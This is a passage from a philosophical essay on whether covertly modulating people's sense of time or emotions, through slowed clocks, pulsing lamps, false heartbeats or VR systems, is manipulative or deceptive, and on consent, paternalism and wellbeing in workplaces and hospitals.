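The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is too broad. Klenk mentions a nurse assisting in an operation, whose influence the patient doesn't notice. If the nurse puts a warm blanket over an unconscious patient, the patient doesn't know and can't reason about it, but this isn't manipulation. The nurse isn't hiding anything and isn't trying to steer a choice. Susser and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition requires an intention, a decision and a weakness to exploit. With those conditions added, the first premise becomes much more plausible:

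1. It is manipulative to influence a person's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting a weakness in how they decide.

The second premise then requires that covert modulation influence decisions in this way, and often it doesn't. A patient whose afternoon feels shorter may eat the same dinner, take the same medicine and go home on the same day. The modulation may not even bypass the patient's reasoning, because people don't normally reason their way to feeling that time is dragging. A painkiller also changes how something feels without giving the patient a reason, and people don't usually object to it on that ground.

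A painkiller can also make the premise true. Suppose a coach secretly puts one in an athlete's drink to keep them playing on an injured ankle. Athletes use pain to decide when to stop, and the coach removes it to change that decision. People can use their sense of time in the same way. A shopper may leave when it feels as though half an hour has gone, and a worker may ask for a break, refuse overtime or look for another job because the days feel endless. If an operator alters the sense of time to change one of these decisions, the revised argument works.

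Much therefore depends on what the operator is trying to achieve. One test is whether the operator would still run the system if it changed nobody's behaviour. A hospital that wanted only to relieve boredom would still run it, but the virtual store wouldn't, because its aim is to lengthen visits. The answer for a factory is less clear, because an employer might want both happier workers and fewer resignations. An employer who wanted only happier workers might still get fewer resignations, and Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't cover unintended effects.

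Even where the argument succeeds, the system may not be wrong all things considered. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative but may still be justified by its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one plausible view that starts from a presumption against manipulation. Some settings, such as a play that works on the audience's emotions, remove the presumption altogether, and in others a strong enough reason can outweigh it. A horror game in a headset is probably like the play. But a benefit to the person doesn't settle whether manipulation is justified, because people who object to nudges often know that the nudges are meant to help.

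### Whether a feeling can be faulty

A critic could also drop the requirement that a decision must change. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025) reports a list of five ways advertising in virtual and augmented reality can be manipulative, including "inducing artificial emotions". Film scores also induce emotions artificially, so a further test is needed to identify manipulation. One possible test, based on Noggle's definition, is whether the emotion suits the situation.

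That test works fairly well for fear and calm. A student who is terrified of a routine exam is probably more frightened than the exam warrants, so a wristband that calms them brings their emotion closer to the ideal. If the wristband makes a worker equally calm with one hand near an unguarded press, it moves their emotion further from the ideal.

Noggle's account works badly for the experience of time, because there is no right answer to how long an hour should feel. If the lamp changes only how fast the hour seems to go, the account gives no reason to call it manipulative. If the lamp also makes workers misjudge how much time has passed, the account can apply, because they now hold a false belief and beliefs are supposed to be true.

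In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree instead of defining it strictly. Cohen thinks people use the word when someone seems aptly described as being operated like a mechanism. Signs of this include exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency and effects that the target doesn't want. A closed-loop system fits the metaphor unusually well, since it controls a person's boredom much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. This may explain why such systems make people uneasy even when they do no harm. But Cohen also argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, and counts as manipulation the small kindnesses that put a nervous guest at ease, so the unease alone is a weak argument against these systems.

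### When a feeling becomes a false belief

An altered feeling leads to a false belief when the person draws a wrong conclusion from it. A patient who says "that went quickly" is describing an experience. If the patient adds "it can't be three o'clock yet" when it is already half past three, the feeling has produced a false belief. A glance at a clock would correct that belief, but in a windowless room without clocks the patient would probably stay misled.

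Whether the heartbeat deceives a person depends mainly on where they think the sensation comes from. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between displays that only annotate a person's view and those that enter their mental model of reality. It attributes the difference to distal attribution, the process by which the mind turns perceptions into a picture of the world. The same taps on the skin give a student an accurate picture if they feel like a wristband tapping, and an inaccurate one if they feel like the student's own slow pulse.

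Something can also seem real to people who know it isn't. *Is It Real?* (2026) reports a mixed-reality experiment in which 88 per cent of participants walked around virtual obstacles, but only 12 per cent mistook them for physical objects. The researchers attributed the detours to safety habits and lingering doubt. One participant still perceived a basket of fruit after confirming that the fruit was virtual. Participants also used product labels to make choices after recognising that the labels were virtual.

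These results show that a system can influence people's decisions without deceiving them. Most of the people who took a detour had no false belief, so an operator who wanted to move them to the left wouldn't have needed to deceive them. Similarly, a shopper might know that the virtual sun runs fast and still leave late. An operator who deceived nobody may therefore still have manipulated people.

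A false belief can also come before the feeling and cause it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) argues that the way a system is described can create expectations that change how people respond to it. An employer who told workers that an ordinary lamp "adapts to your brain to make work easier" might really make their work feel easier, but would still plainly be deceiving them.

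### The slowed clock and the pulsing lamp

The slowed clock and the lamp can have the same immediate result. Suppose the clock loses five minutes an hour, and the lamp makes an hour feel like 55 minutes. After the first hour, a worker exposed to either one might say that 55 minutes had passed.

The most obvious difference is in pay. If the shift ends when the slow clock shows that eight hours have gone by, its true length is:

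8 hours × 60 / 55 = 8.73 hours

The employer gets about 44 minutes of unpaid work from each worker. Workers under the lamp lose no time, as long as an accurate clock decides when they go home. But neither result is inherent to the method. An employer could run the clock slow all morning and fast all afternoon, so that everyone left on time, and a freelancer who worked under the lamp and guessed their hours when billing would undercharge by five minutes an hour.

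The clock that catches up is the better comparison, because it seems worse than the lamp even though no worker loses pay. One reason is that people rely on clocks, but not lamps, to tell the time. By hanging a clock on the wall, the employer invites workers to trust it, and then takes advantage of that trust.

The other reason is that people use beliefs about the time for many purposes. A worker who wrongly thinks it is ten to one may miss a phone call to a doctor, take medicine late or leave a child waiting at a school gate. The employer can't foresee all these uses, so can't promise that the false belief is harmless. A feeling that the morning is going quickly has fewer consequences, as long as the worker checks a clock before acting on it. The same objection applies to a clock that is slowed to make patients less bored in a doctor's waiting room, because a patient who relies on it may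 get a parking fine.

### The case for benevolent deception

Some designers think deception can benefit the person deceived. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, describe benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They argue that researchers had worked hard to eliminate malicious deception but ignored the useful kind, which was already everywhere in design.

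Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes many examples of deception, some from Adar's collection. When early electronic telephone exchanges made an error in the 1960s, they connected the call to a wrong number, so callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. Signs at amusement parks overstate the length of queues, and many buttons for closing lift doors do nothing. A home for older people in Düsseldorf has a fake bus stop outside. Residents with dementia who wander out looking for a way home sit there and wait until someone invites them back inside.

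The example closest to an experience-altering system is a robot for people recovering the use of an arm. Adar explains in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* that patients often have a fixed idea of how far they can move. If a patient managed 10 degrees yesterday, the robot might report 9 today when the true figure is 10. The patient tries harder and reaches 11. Shim and Arkin (2016) call this "other-oriented" deception because it is for the good of the person deceived. They tested a version of it with elderly people.

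Adar's comments suggest that acceptable deception has to benefit the user and should serve a goal the user has chosen. Malevolent deception, by contrast, benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. Adar told Vice that a map program that exaggerates journey times is "probably more ethically okay" if its user has decided to become punctual, but questionable if a company has decided what kind of person the user should be. Even so, Adar thinks transparency is generally the best option.

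### Objections to benevolent deception

The condition about benefit is weaker than it sounds, because the developer usually judges whether it has been met. TurboTax, an American tax-filing program, shows an animated progress bar while it appears to check the user's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Just wait…trust me* (2017), the animation is preset, and the delay is meant to build customers' confidence in the product. A nervous customer may well feel better, and the company benefits from that confidence whether the program's calculations are right or wrong. But the bar would look the same in either case, so it gives customers no good reason for the confidence it creates.

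Deception can also reduce trust in honest systems. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) examined the external displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people nearby. Participants rated their trust in the display from 0 to 10 after each encounter. Those who had been warned that it might deceive them gave significantly lower ratings, whether or not it did. If hospitals became known for using false clocks for patients' benefit, patients would have reason to doubt the accurate ones. The loss of trust would do the most harm where people most need to believe a display, such as a heart monitor.

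Pacific Standard notes that the idea of such deception seems to have come from medicine, where doctors sometimes softened or withheld a diagnosis. Doctors and technology companies both know far more than the people who depend on them, which makes deception easier and harder to challenge. The Prindle Institute (2016) adds that a patient whose doctor gives some warning about a placebo can go along with it knowingly, while someone who turns a dummy thermostat can't. Whether prior agreement would remove the wrong is a question about consent, but agreement might also weaken the deception. Adar concedes this of the map program, since a user who has asked for false journey times knows they are false and has to play along.

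Finally, a benevolent deceiver should be able to show that the truth wouldn't work as well. The arm robot may pass this test, because its effect seems to depend on the patient believing the number. The school's false heartbeat doesn't pass yet. BoostMeUp calmed people without any false statement about their pulse, so the school could at least try an honest label first.

### How each account judges the four cases

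For the table, suppose that the employer slows the clock to get unpaid work and that the school wants only to calm the student.

| Account | Waiting-room music | Slowed clock | Pulsing lamp | False heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if meant to change a decision | Unclear, as no decision need change |
| Bypassing reason | Manipulative only on a loose reading | Doubtful, as workers reason from false evidence | Manipulative only on a loose reading | Doubtful, for the same reason as the clock |
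| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative if meant to make workers misjudge the time | Manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Probably manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Deception (a false belief caused on purpose) | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive if meant to make workers misjudge the time | Deceptive |

It is unclear whether the heartbeat example is manipulation on the first account, because Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation but define manipulation as influence on decisions. A lie that changes only someone's mood would count as manipulation under the first statement but not the second. If the school lied to stop the student from walking out of the exam, the lie would count as manipulation under both.

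Klenk's definition probably includes the music, because a clinic that wants calm patients is unlikely to care whether a melody shows them any reason to be calm. Few people would object to the music, so on this account calling something manipulative can't be much of a criticism. The hidden-influence account is closer to what people usually mean by "manipulative", at least for systems that work in secret. It also explains why the store and the hospital seem different even when they use the same virtual sun, since the store is trying to change when people leave.

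The slowed clock is the easiest case to condemn because the employer deceives the workers and takes their time, which is wrong whether or not we have a theory of manipulation. The lamp is the hardest. If the employer uses it to get people to accept overtime, it is manipulative for the same reason as the store's sun. If the employer uses it only to make a dull hour more pleasant, and leaves an accurate clock on the wall, it is probably neither manipulative nor deceptive, though the workers could still fairly complain that nobody asked them.

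## Consent to a change one will not notice

The employer could answer the workers' complaint about the lamp by asking their permission first. Permission can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, gives the example of taking money, which is stealing without permission and borrowing with it. But permission has this effect only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet when people won't notice the change they are agreeing to.

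### The usual conditions

Doctors and researchers generally treat consent as valid if the person has adequate information, understands it, agrees voluntarily and can withdraw later. The University of Nevada, Reno's guide for researchers, *342. Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* (2024), bases the requirements of information and voluntariness on respect for persons and acknowledges that misleading participants compromises their consent.

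Covert modulation affects all four conditions, but not equally:

- Information is hard to give in full when a detailed description would spoil the effect. A school that wants students to take a vibration for their own pulse can't tell them that it isn't.
- Understanding is difficult because people have little experience to go on. Most adults know what alcohol does to them before they accept a drink, but few know what it is like to have an afternoon artificially shortened.
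- Voluntariness depends mostly on who is asking. Secrecy doesn't force anyone to agree, though it can keep people from learning that there is something to refuse.
- Withdrawal is most at risk, because people don't ask to stop something they don't know about.

### The argument from withdrawal

The last of these conditions leads to the main argument against relying on consent given beforehand:

1. Consent to something that continues over time is valid only while the person can withdraw it.
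2. To withdraw consent, the person has to know that the thing is happening.
3. Covert modulation removes that knowledge.
4. Therefore, prior consent is not enough to justify covert modulation.

The first premise, that valid consent requires the power to withdraw it, has exceptions. A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw consent during the operation, yet the consent remains valid. But the operation requires anaesthesia, it ends within hours, and an anaesthetist watches over the patient throughout. None of this is true of a worker under a lamp, who is awake and able to decide. So the premise holds for people who could keep the power to stop, unless there is a strong reason to take it away.

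The second premise is ambiguous between knowing that a system is in use and noticing each stimulus. A person needs only the first to be able to withdraw. People who take pills for high blood pressure usually can't feel them working, but they know that they take one every morning and can stop. Likewise, someone who has heard about redirected walking can take off the headset without ever sensing the scene turn. The argument therefore works against an operator who hides the whole system, but not against one who hides only the moments when it acts.

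Even so, being able to stop is of little use to people who don't know when they might want to. If the lamp makes a worker irritable by four o'clock, the worker may blame a bad night's sleep. Prior consent is much stronger if the operator has also told people which effects to look out for. Operators would find that difficult at present, because the same stimulus can affect two people in opposite ways and nobody has studied the effects of months of use.

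### Agreeing to be kept unaware

One reply is that people can agree in advance not to be told everything. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, called this "second order consent", now better known as authorised deception. Researchers tell people before they enrol that the study involves deception, but not what the deception is.

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) includes a model consent form for studies that deceive participants. The form states that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that the investigators will explain the misdescribed aspects at the end.

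The balanced placebo design separates the effect of a drug from the effect of believing one has taken it. Some people receive the drug and others a dummy, and researchers tell half of each group that they have the drug and half that they have the dummy, so half of all participants are misinformed. Researchers at the University of Tübingen used authorised deception in a similar design in *Mental Training for Better Achievement*. They warned all participants that the information they were given might be incomplete. They then told some people who were about to receive the real training that they were in the control group, and told some people in the control group that they would receive the real training. Afterwards they explained the deception.

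Miller and colleagues describe one direct test of whether a warning makes people suspicious and so spoils the results. In it, 68 psychology students read transcripts from a rape trial and heard either the true verdict or a false one. Half had signed a form saying that they might be "purposefully misinformed". The warning did not change how they assigned responsibility. But psychology students often expect some deception anyway, as Miller and colleagues admit, so the result may not hold for hospital patients.

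The more serious problem is that such an agreement may cover changes the person would object to. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, argues that deception is incompatible with informed consent and looks for a different justification, which he calls indirect consent. Miller and colleagues partly agree, claiming only that authorised deception is compatible with the spirit of informed consent. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that people have different ethical, religious and personal concerns, which researchers may be unable to discover without discussing the details. A patient who was happy for a hospital to alter the lighting might object strongly to a false heartbeat, but a general agreement to "some deception" would include both.

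Um proposes two ways to make the agreement more specific. In domain specification, researchers say what the deception may concern but not what it is. Poker players, for example, accept that others will bluff about their cards, but they haven't agreed to let anyone hide a card in a sleeve. In disjunctive informing, researchers list the possibilities without saying which is real. They might tell participants that a pill is either medicine or sugar.

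Both methods suit covert modulation well. A hospital could tell patients that the light and sound in their room will change on some days to make time seem to pass faster, and that the clocks and the staff will always give the right time. The hospital would then conceal only the schedule. Um expects disjunctive informing to leave the results unbiased, but this is too optimistic where the effect depends on belief. Someone told that a vibration "may or may not" be their pulse will probably be less convinced that it is than someone told that it is. Even so, advance agreement is a good answer to the withdrawal argument when it covers a specified kind of change for a specified purpose and the person can still stop the change.

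### Binding one's later self

Some people might want to give up even that power. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A worker who dreads the last hour of the shift could ask for the lamp and add, "Don't turn it off if I change my mind." *Real Virtuality*, a code of ethics for virtual reality (Madary and Metzinger, 2016), notes that people often choose to reduce their own autonomy, for instance by drinking alcohol.

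Keeping people unaware of a change at their own request is much easier to defend than holding them to that request after they ask to stop. Odysseus had reason to distrust his later judgment because he knew the song would corrupt it. The worker has no such reason. By Thursday they have spent several days under the lamp, so a wish to stop is probably better informed than Monday's wish to start. Odysseus could also feel the ropes, and he knew the crew would untie him once the ship had passed the island. His example might support a short period of modulation that someone designs for themselves, such as during a dental procedure they are afraid of abandoning, but it gives an employer no reason to refuse when a worker asks to stop.

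### Stopping without noticing, and finding out later

A stop control can work even for people who do not notice the stimulation. A switch can end all stimulation, whether or not any is active at the time, and a timer can end it after an agreed period unless the person renews it. The switch is useful only if the person has some reason to press it. The timer avoids this problem because the person decides on a known date whether to continue.

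If a system asks someone whether to continue while it is keeping them calm, its effect may partly determine their answer. The operator would do better to switch it off first and ask later, perhaps the next morning.

Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study after it ends, is the usual remedy for deception in experiments. According to work that Um cites, it is meant to remove false beliefs, relieve distress, justify the deception and let people withdraw their data. Oklahoma State University goes further and says in its guidance that one goal of undeceiving participants is "to repair the breach of informed consent". Um thinks this is impossible because people who learn the truth afterwards can understand, forgive or tolerate what happened, but can no longer decline to take part. Miller and colleagues similarly argue that debriefing doesn't cancel the violation, just as compensation doesn't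 cancel the infringement of a person's rights.

That seems right for a single session. But if someone uses the system repeatedly, an explanation on Monday evening lets them make an informed decision about Tuesday. It doesn't excuse the covert change on Monday, and an operator who planned to keep the secret for months couldn't use it. Still, it makes a short first trial less objectionable than a long one.

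### What researchers tell people

Madary and Metzinger recommend that consent forms for virtual reality experiments state that immersion can have lasting effects on behaviour and that some risks may be unknown. They cite an experiment in which people who had inhabited an aged version of their own body later set aside more money for retirement. The form need not name the effect under study, since doing so could spoil the experiment, but it must tell participants that an effect is possible.

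The code also recommends continuous reminders, such as a small symbol in the display, while researchers are recording a person's behaviour. Someone who agrees to recording in a game might switch to a view of the street or a family party and forget that the recording continues. The recommendation concerns data, but the same reasoning applies to modulation, and a symbol could show that a system was active without drawing attention to any one stimulus. Madary and Metzinger also warn that even a beneficial change may violate people's autonomy if they have not sought it.

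Researchers who study the sense of time differ in how much they tell their volunteers. In the experiment with 42 short events, Niknam and colleagues told participants, in speech and writing, that they could interrupt, leave or withdraw consent without consequences. The participants knew they would be estimating durations, and the researchers explained the study's objectives afterwards. The procedure took about 45 minutes.

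Experiments with false clocks depend on much more secrecy. Matta, Duclay and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Time Shapes Physical Fatigue Accumulation and Its Neural Oscillatory Correlates*, had 24 people tense a thigh muscle 100 times in each of four sessions. Each contraction lasted 10 or 12 seconds. In one session the clock showed 10 seconds when 12 had passed, and in another it showed 12 when 10 had passed. The participants knew they could withdraw, but the researchers told them only that the study compared short and long contractions, with a repeat of each to check the measurements. No one reported noticing the false clocks, and the participants learned of the deception after the study.

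The slow clock appeared to delay fatigue. Electrical activity in the muscle, which rises as a muscle tires, rose more slowly than when people did the same work with an accurate clock. But their loss of maximum strength did not differ significantly between sessions, so the benefit is uncertain. In the session with the slow clock, each person held the contractions for about 200 seconds longer in total than the clock showed. The session with the fast clock cancelled this out, so over the four sessions they did roughly the amount of work the researchers had described. Matta and colleagues suggest that the findings could help improve workers' endurance, productivity and safety. An employer who used only the slow clock would get the extra work with no shorter session to offset it.

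In *Physical healing as a function of perceived time*, Aungle and Langer (2023) recruited 33 people for a study of "personality and healing", made small bruises on their forearms with suction cups, and had them watch the marks for 28 minutes beside a timer. The timer ran at normal, half or double speed. The researchers collected phones and watches, supposedly to prevent distractions, which also left participants with no other way to check the time. They report that the bruises healed most with the fast timer and least with the slow one. The participants had consented to the bruises without knowing that the researchers expected the half-speed timer to slow their healing. The harm was trivial, but most people would want to know this before agreeing.

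Sometimes researchers could easily have given a more specific warning. Mouatt, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *What I see and what I feel*, had 20 people cycle through virtual hills while the pedals' resistance stayed the same. The cyclists gave written consent but didn't know that the resistance was constant. They felt slightly worse on the illusory descents than on flat ground, by 0.21 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Um uses this experiment to illustrate domain specification. Researchers could tell people that some of what they see may be deceptive, and then ask whether they still want to take part.

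### From an experiment to a daily product

An operator can't simply borrow these procedures for a product. Under the American Psychological Association's rules, which Miller and colleagues quote, psychologists may use deception only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. A hospital that only wants its patients to be less bored isn't running an experiment, so it would need evidence that telling patients would stop the treatment from working, and no such evidence exists for most of these techniques.

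A factory worker would also be exposed for much longer than a research participant. Niknam and colleagues' procedure lasted 45 minutes, while a worker on 220 eight-hour shifts a year would be exposed for 1,760 hours. Madary and Metzinger noted in 2016 that research on virtual reality typically involved minutes of immersion, not hours, and called for long-term studies. An honest consent form would therefore have to disclose far more uncertainty about the risks of a year's exposure than about those of a few minutes.

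Researchers can also promise an explanation when an experiment ends, but a product that people use every day has no natural point at which to give one. It usually has no independent committee to check whether the secrecy is necessary, either.

Finally, people have different relationships with researchers than with those who care for them. Miller and colleagues argue that deception that would be fraudulent in medical care can be acceptable in research, because research aims at general knowledge and participants should know this. They make an exception for doctors who experiment on their own patients. In one study they criticise, a doctor tested pain relief on regular patients, women with irritable bowel syndrome, using dummy treatments that the women thought were drugs. If an experiment is doubtful in such circumstances, it would be even harder to justify a ward covertly altering its patients'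 experience as part of their care.

### Workers, patients and teams

Workers can feel more pressure to consent than volunteers in an experiment, because a worker who leaves loses a wage, while a volunteer may lose only a gift card. Even if the employer promises that nobody has to use the system, a worker on a temporary contract may worry that refusing will count against them. Keeping the choice private can reduce this pressure. If every worker wore an identical wristband and could secretly switch off its effects, a manager wouldn't know who had declined. This wouldn't work for a lamp above a shared bench, or if the employer could see the data.

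Illness, pain or medication can also impair judgment, and a patient who understands the system in the morning may be confused by evening. Madary and Metzinger also warn that patients may overestimate a treatment just because it uses new technology. A nurse or relative who knew when the system was active could watch for distress and stop it, much as an anaesthetist protects someone who is unconscious. This would be a reasonable safeguard for a patient who had agreed while well.

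Secrecy could itself harm some patients. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* includes the worry that knowing about a deception might make depressed participants anxious, even if they had consented to it. The problem could be worse in schizophrenia, one of the conditions for which VirtualTimes hoped to develop therapies. A patient who suspected that someone was secretly altering the room would be right, and staff who didn't know about the system might record the suspicion as a symptom.

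Teams raise a problem that individual consent can't fully solve. Niknam and colleagues suggest that modulation could improve wellbeing and productivity in teams by synchronising members' pace. Suppose an hour at the bench feels like 50 minutes to Ana, 60 to Ben and 70 to Chloe, and the system brings everyone to 60. Chloe's day becomes easier and Ben's stays the same, but each hour now feels ten minutes longer to Ana. A consent form that described only the benefit to the team would not tell Ana that her hours would feel longer.

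Requiring everyone's agreement would protect Ana, but unanimous agreement is hard to get. If each of ten workers had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten would agree only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A worker who refused alone would be blocking something that nine colleagues wanted, and would probably feel some pressure to give in.

Teams settle some shared conditions by majority, such as which radio station to play, and a worker who dislikes the music can hear it, complain about it and wear earplugs. A worker outvoted on covert synchronisation can't tell how much of a long day is due to the system. Separate devices would let Ana opt out of the stimulation, though not out of working beside people whose pace had changed. At the least, each member should know the likely effect on themselves and be able to leave without stopping the system for everyone else.

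### Consent given inside a headset

People often accept a digital system's terms without reading them. Madary and Metzinger cite an estimate that reading the privacy policies of the websites one uses would take 244 hours a year. A headset can make careful consent even harder. Hadan, Valiquette and colleagues surveyed 481 users about deceptive requests for personal data, using eight scenarios from commercial virtual reality (*Rushed by Discomfort, Trapped by Immersion*, 2026).

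They found that such designs can exploit bodily strain as well as weaknesses in judgment, and called this "Ergonomic Susceptibility". Someone with an aching neck, for example, might accept a request just to dismiss it. Users were also more likely to accept invasive requests that seemed to preserve their immersion. Many recognised the manipulation, but experience with other technology could leave them resigned to it.

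The survey concerned privacy, not changes to the sense of time, and answers about scenarios may differ from what people do in a headset. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that an "I agree" in the middle of a session shows considered consent, and it shows that recognising manipulation may not be enough to make people refuse. The same sensors that run a closed loop could further weaken consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Manipulative and Deceptive Design* gives the example of a system that tracks where users are looking and places a privacy notice out of their view.

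Commercial virtual reality doesn't yet seem to rely on such methods. *Studying Immersive Deception* (Hadan, 2025) found that deceptive design in the applications examined mostly used ordinary windows and checkboxes, and it found no cases of "perception-hacking". But many users felt powerless and regarded deceptive design as standard in the industry. Asking for consent before the headset goes on can keep discomfort and immersion from influencing the decision, but people who expect to be manipulated whatever they choose may still agree without really wanting to.

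## Autonomy, wellbeing and the interests of the operator

A worker can understand the pulsing lamp, agree to it freely and remain able to switch it off, and still be worse off for working under it. Consent permits the employer to use the lamp, but it does not establish whether the lamp benefits the worker or whether the employer gains more from it than the worker does.

### Acting on one's own goals and feeling in control

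Autonomy here can mean acting on goals one would still endorse after thinking them over. It can also mean a feeling of control, the sense that one is making things happen oneself.

Making a decision oneself and getting an outcome that fits one's goals and values usually go together, and researchers often fail to separate them. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI). Only 58 explicitly defined autonomy or agency. Most dealt with whether people carried out actions or made decisions themselves, but only 41 covered whether the outcome fitted the person's own goals and values.

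People can feel in control when they aren't. Bennett and colleagues describe experiments in which electrodes made people's muscles respond to an event before they could do so themselves. Delaying the stimulation slightly made people feel more in control, though the machine still acted first. In the star experiments, people felt much more in control of a replayed recording than of slow, steady stars, although they controlled neither.

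People can also get what they want and still feel less in control. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites a study in which a little help from a computer supported people's sense of agency, but a lot of help lowered it, even when it helped them reach their goals. Similarly, a nervous speaker who sets a wristband to a slow beat to calm down may not feel that they calmed themselves.

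An employer therefore can't show that a system respects workers' autonomy just by asking them whether they feel in control. A system that changes how work feels might lead workers to report more control without giving them any. In some of the research Bennett and colleagues reviewed, the company got better work or more loyal customers, while users mostly got a better experience. In one case, workers could schedule their own tasks, but extra stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks cancelled out any benefit.

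Goals can change too. If the lamp makes a dull job bearable for ten years, the worker may stop wanting a more interesting one. The worker might then sincerely endorse the lamp, but the lamp would have helped produce that endorsement. Workers' views before the system arrived are therefore better evidence than their views after years of using it, although the later views still have some value, since people adjust to every job.

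### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Seat belt laws are the usual example. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never enough to justify forcing them to do something. But he thought a passer-by could seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there was no time to warn them, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river.

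Philosophers now call the bridge case soft paternalism because the passer-by prevents something the other person hasn't knowingly chosen. Hard paternalism overrides a fully informed choice, as when someone stops a climber who understands the danger and wants to cross anyway.

Hospital staff who secretly made afternoons feel shorter would be replacing patients' judgment with their own on a matter that belongs to the patients. Some philosophers would still hesitate to call this interference, because it leaves the patients' options unchanged. The staff couldn't easily defend it as soft paternalism, since on a long-term ward they have weeks to ask patients what they want, unlike Mill's passer-by, who has no time to ask. The defence works better for a patient with severe dementia who is distressed and can't follow an explanation, because the staff have to guess what that patient would want.

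An employer who uses the lamp to raise output isn't acting paternalistically, because the aim isn't the worker's good. Companies have an obvious reason to describe such systems in terms of wellbeing. The description may be sincere, but it doesn't show whether a company would put wellbeing or output first if the two conflicted.

### The case for relief

Some people will accept pain to escape boredom. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone for 15 minutes with nothing but their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. All had said earlier that they would pay to avoid the shock, but 12 of the 18 men and six of the 24 women gave themselves at least one. Some were probably just curious, but their curiosity about a shock they already disliked suggests that they had little else to enjoy.

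For a patient who spends six weeks in bed, this kind of discomfort adds up. The hospital can't shorten the stay, and a sedative would bring side effects and leave the patient less able to talk to visitors. If a pattern of light could make the afternoons pass more quickly, it would relieve suffering with apparently few drawbacks. The same argument applies to pain during an injection and to the stress of a night shift. Vatakis told CORDIS that the idea is "first and foremost about keeping people in a good state".

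A defender can add, as defenders of nudges do, that surroundings always affect people. Suppose a ward's staff learn that the current lighting makes afternoons feel long and that another setting doesn't. Keeping the current lighting would then also be a choice about how patients feel, and it is hard to see how that choice would show them respect.

This is a good argument for choosing pleasant surroundings. It is a weaker argument for a system that measures each patient and secretly adjusts the lights, because the hospital could install the better lights openly and leave them on. The argument also holds only if the staff know which feelings are bad for patients and removing those feelings does them little harm.

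### Who sets the target

Most people would usually choose ChronoPilot's target, a state of neither stress nor boredom. But a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation may need to feel some fear, and someone whose father has just died may not want to feel calm. A sensor can detect that such people have moved away from their baseline, but not whether they have good reason to.

It isn't obvious whether a well-meaning operator should try to improve a user's experience as it happens or the user's memory of it. Donald Redelmeier, Daniel Kahneman and a colleague studied patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place, without moving it, for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients had more discomfort in total, yet they remembered the procedure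 as less unpleasant. An operator aiming for the best memory would therefore add the extra minutes. Doctors have some reason to care about the memory, since it may affect whether patients return for their next examination, but a patient might reasonably prefer a shorter procedure.

The simplest answer is to let the user set the target. This works well for a wristband that one person wears, but less well when someone else pays for the system, because the supplier will probably offer the settings the buyer wants. A worker who can choose "focused" or "energised" but not "aware of how tired I am" has only a limited say in the target.

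### Boredom and fatigue as signals

Some unpleasant feelings are useful. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly, because nothing makes them take their weight off a broken ankle or their hand off a stove. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues that boredom is useful in a similar way, because it makes people aware that what they are doing no longer satisfies them and pushes them to look for something else.

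Fatigue is the clearest case. Simon Folkard and colleagues pooled studies of workplace injuries and estimated that the risk is about a quarter higher on a twelve-hour shift than on an eight-hour one. Workers can't measure their own risk, so they decide whether to slow down or take a break partly by how tired they feel. That feeling could mislead them. In the thigh-muscle experiment, a slow clock appeared to delay one sign of fatigue, but people still lost about as much strength. Workers who felt fresher without being stronger might keep lifting for too long.

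But signals can be misleading. Exam nerves are often out of proportion to the danger, and chronic pain can continue for years after an injury has healed. A signal is also useful only to someone who can act on it. The long-term patient already knows that lying in bed is dull and can't do much about it, so little is lost if the boredom fades. The production-line worker can ask to change stations, complain to a manager, join a union or look for another job, and boredom may prompt them to do so.

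The lamp also has a collective drawback. If forty people on a line find the work unbearable, the employer has to improve it, pay more or keep hiring replacements. If a lamp makes the same work tolerable, most of that pressure disappears, and the work stays as it was. Some tasks can't be made interesting but still have to be done, and for those the lamp may be the best available improvement. But an employer who can buy a lamp is less likely to find out whether the work could be made more interesting.

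### Whether feeling better is living better

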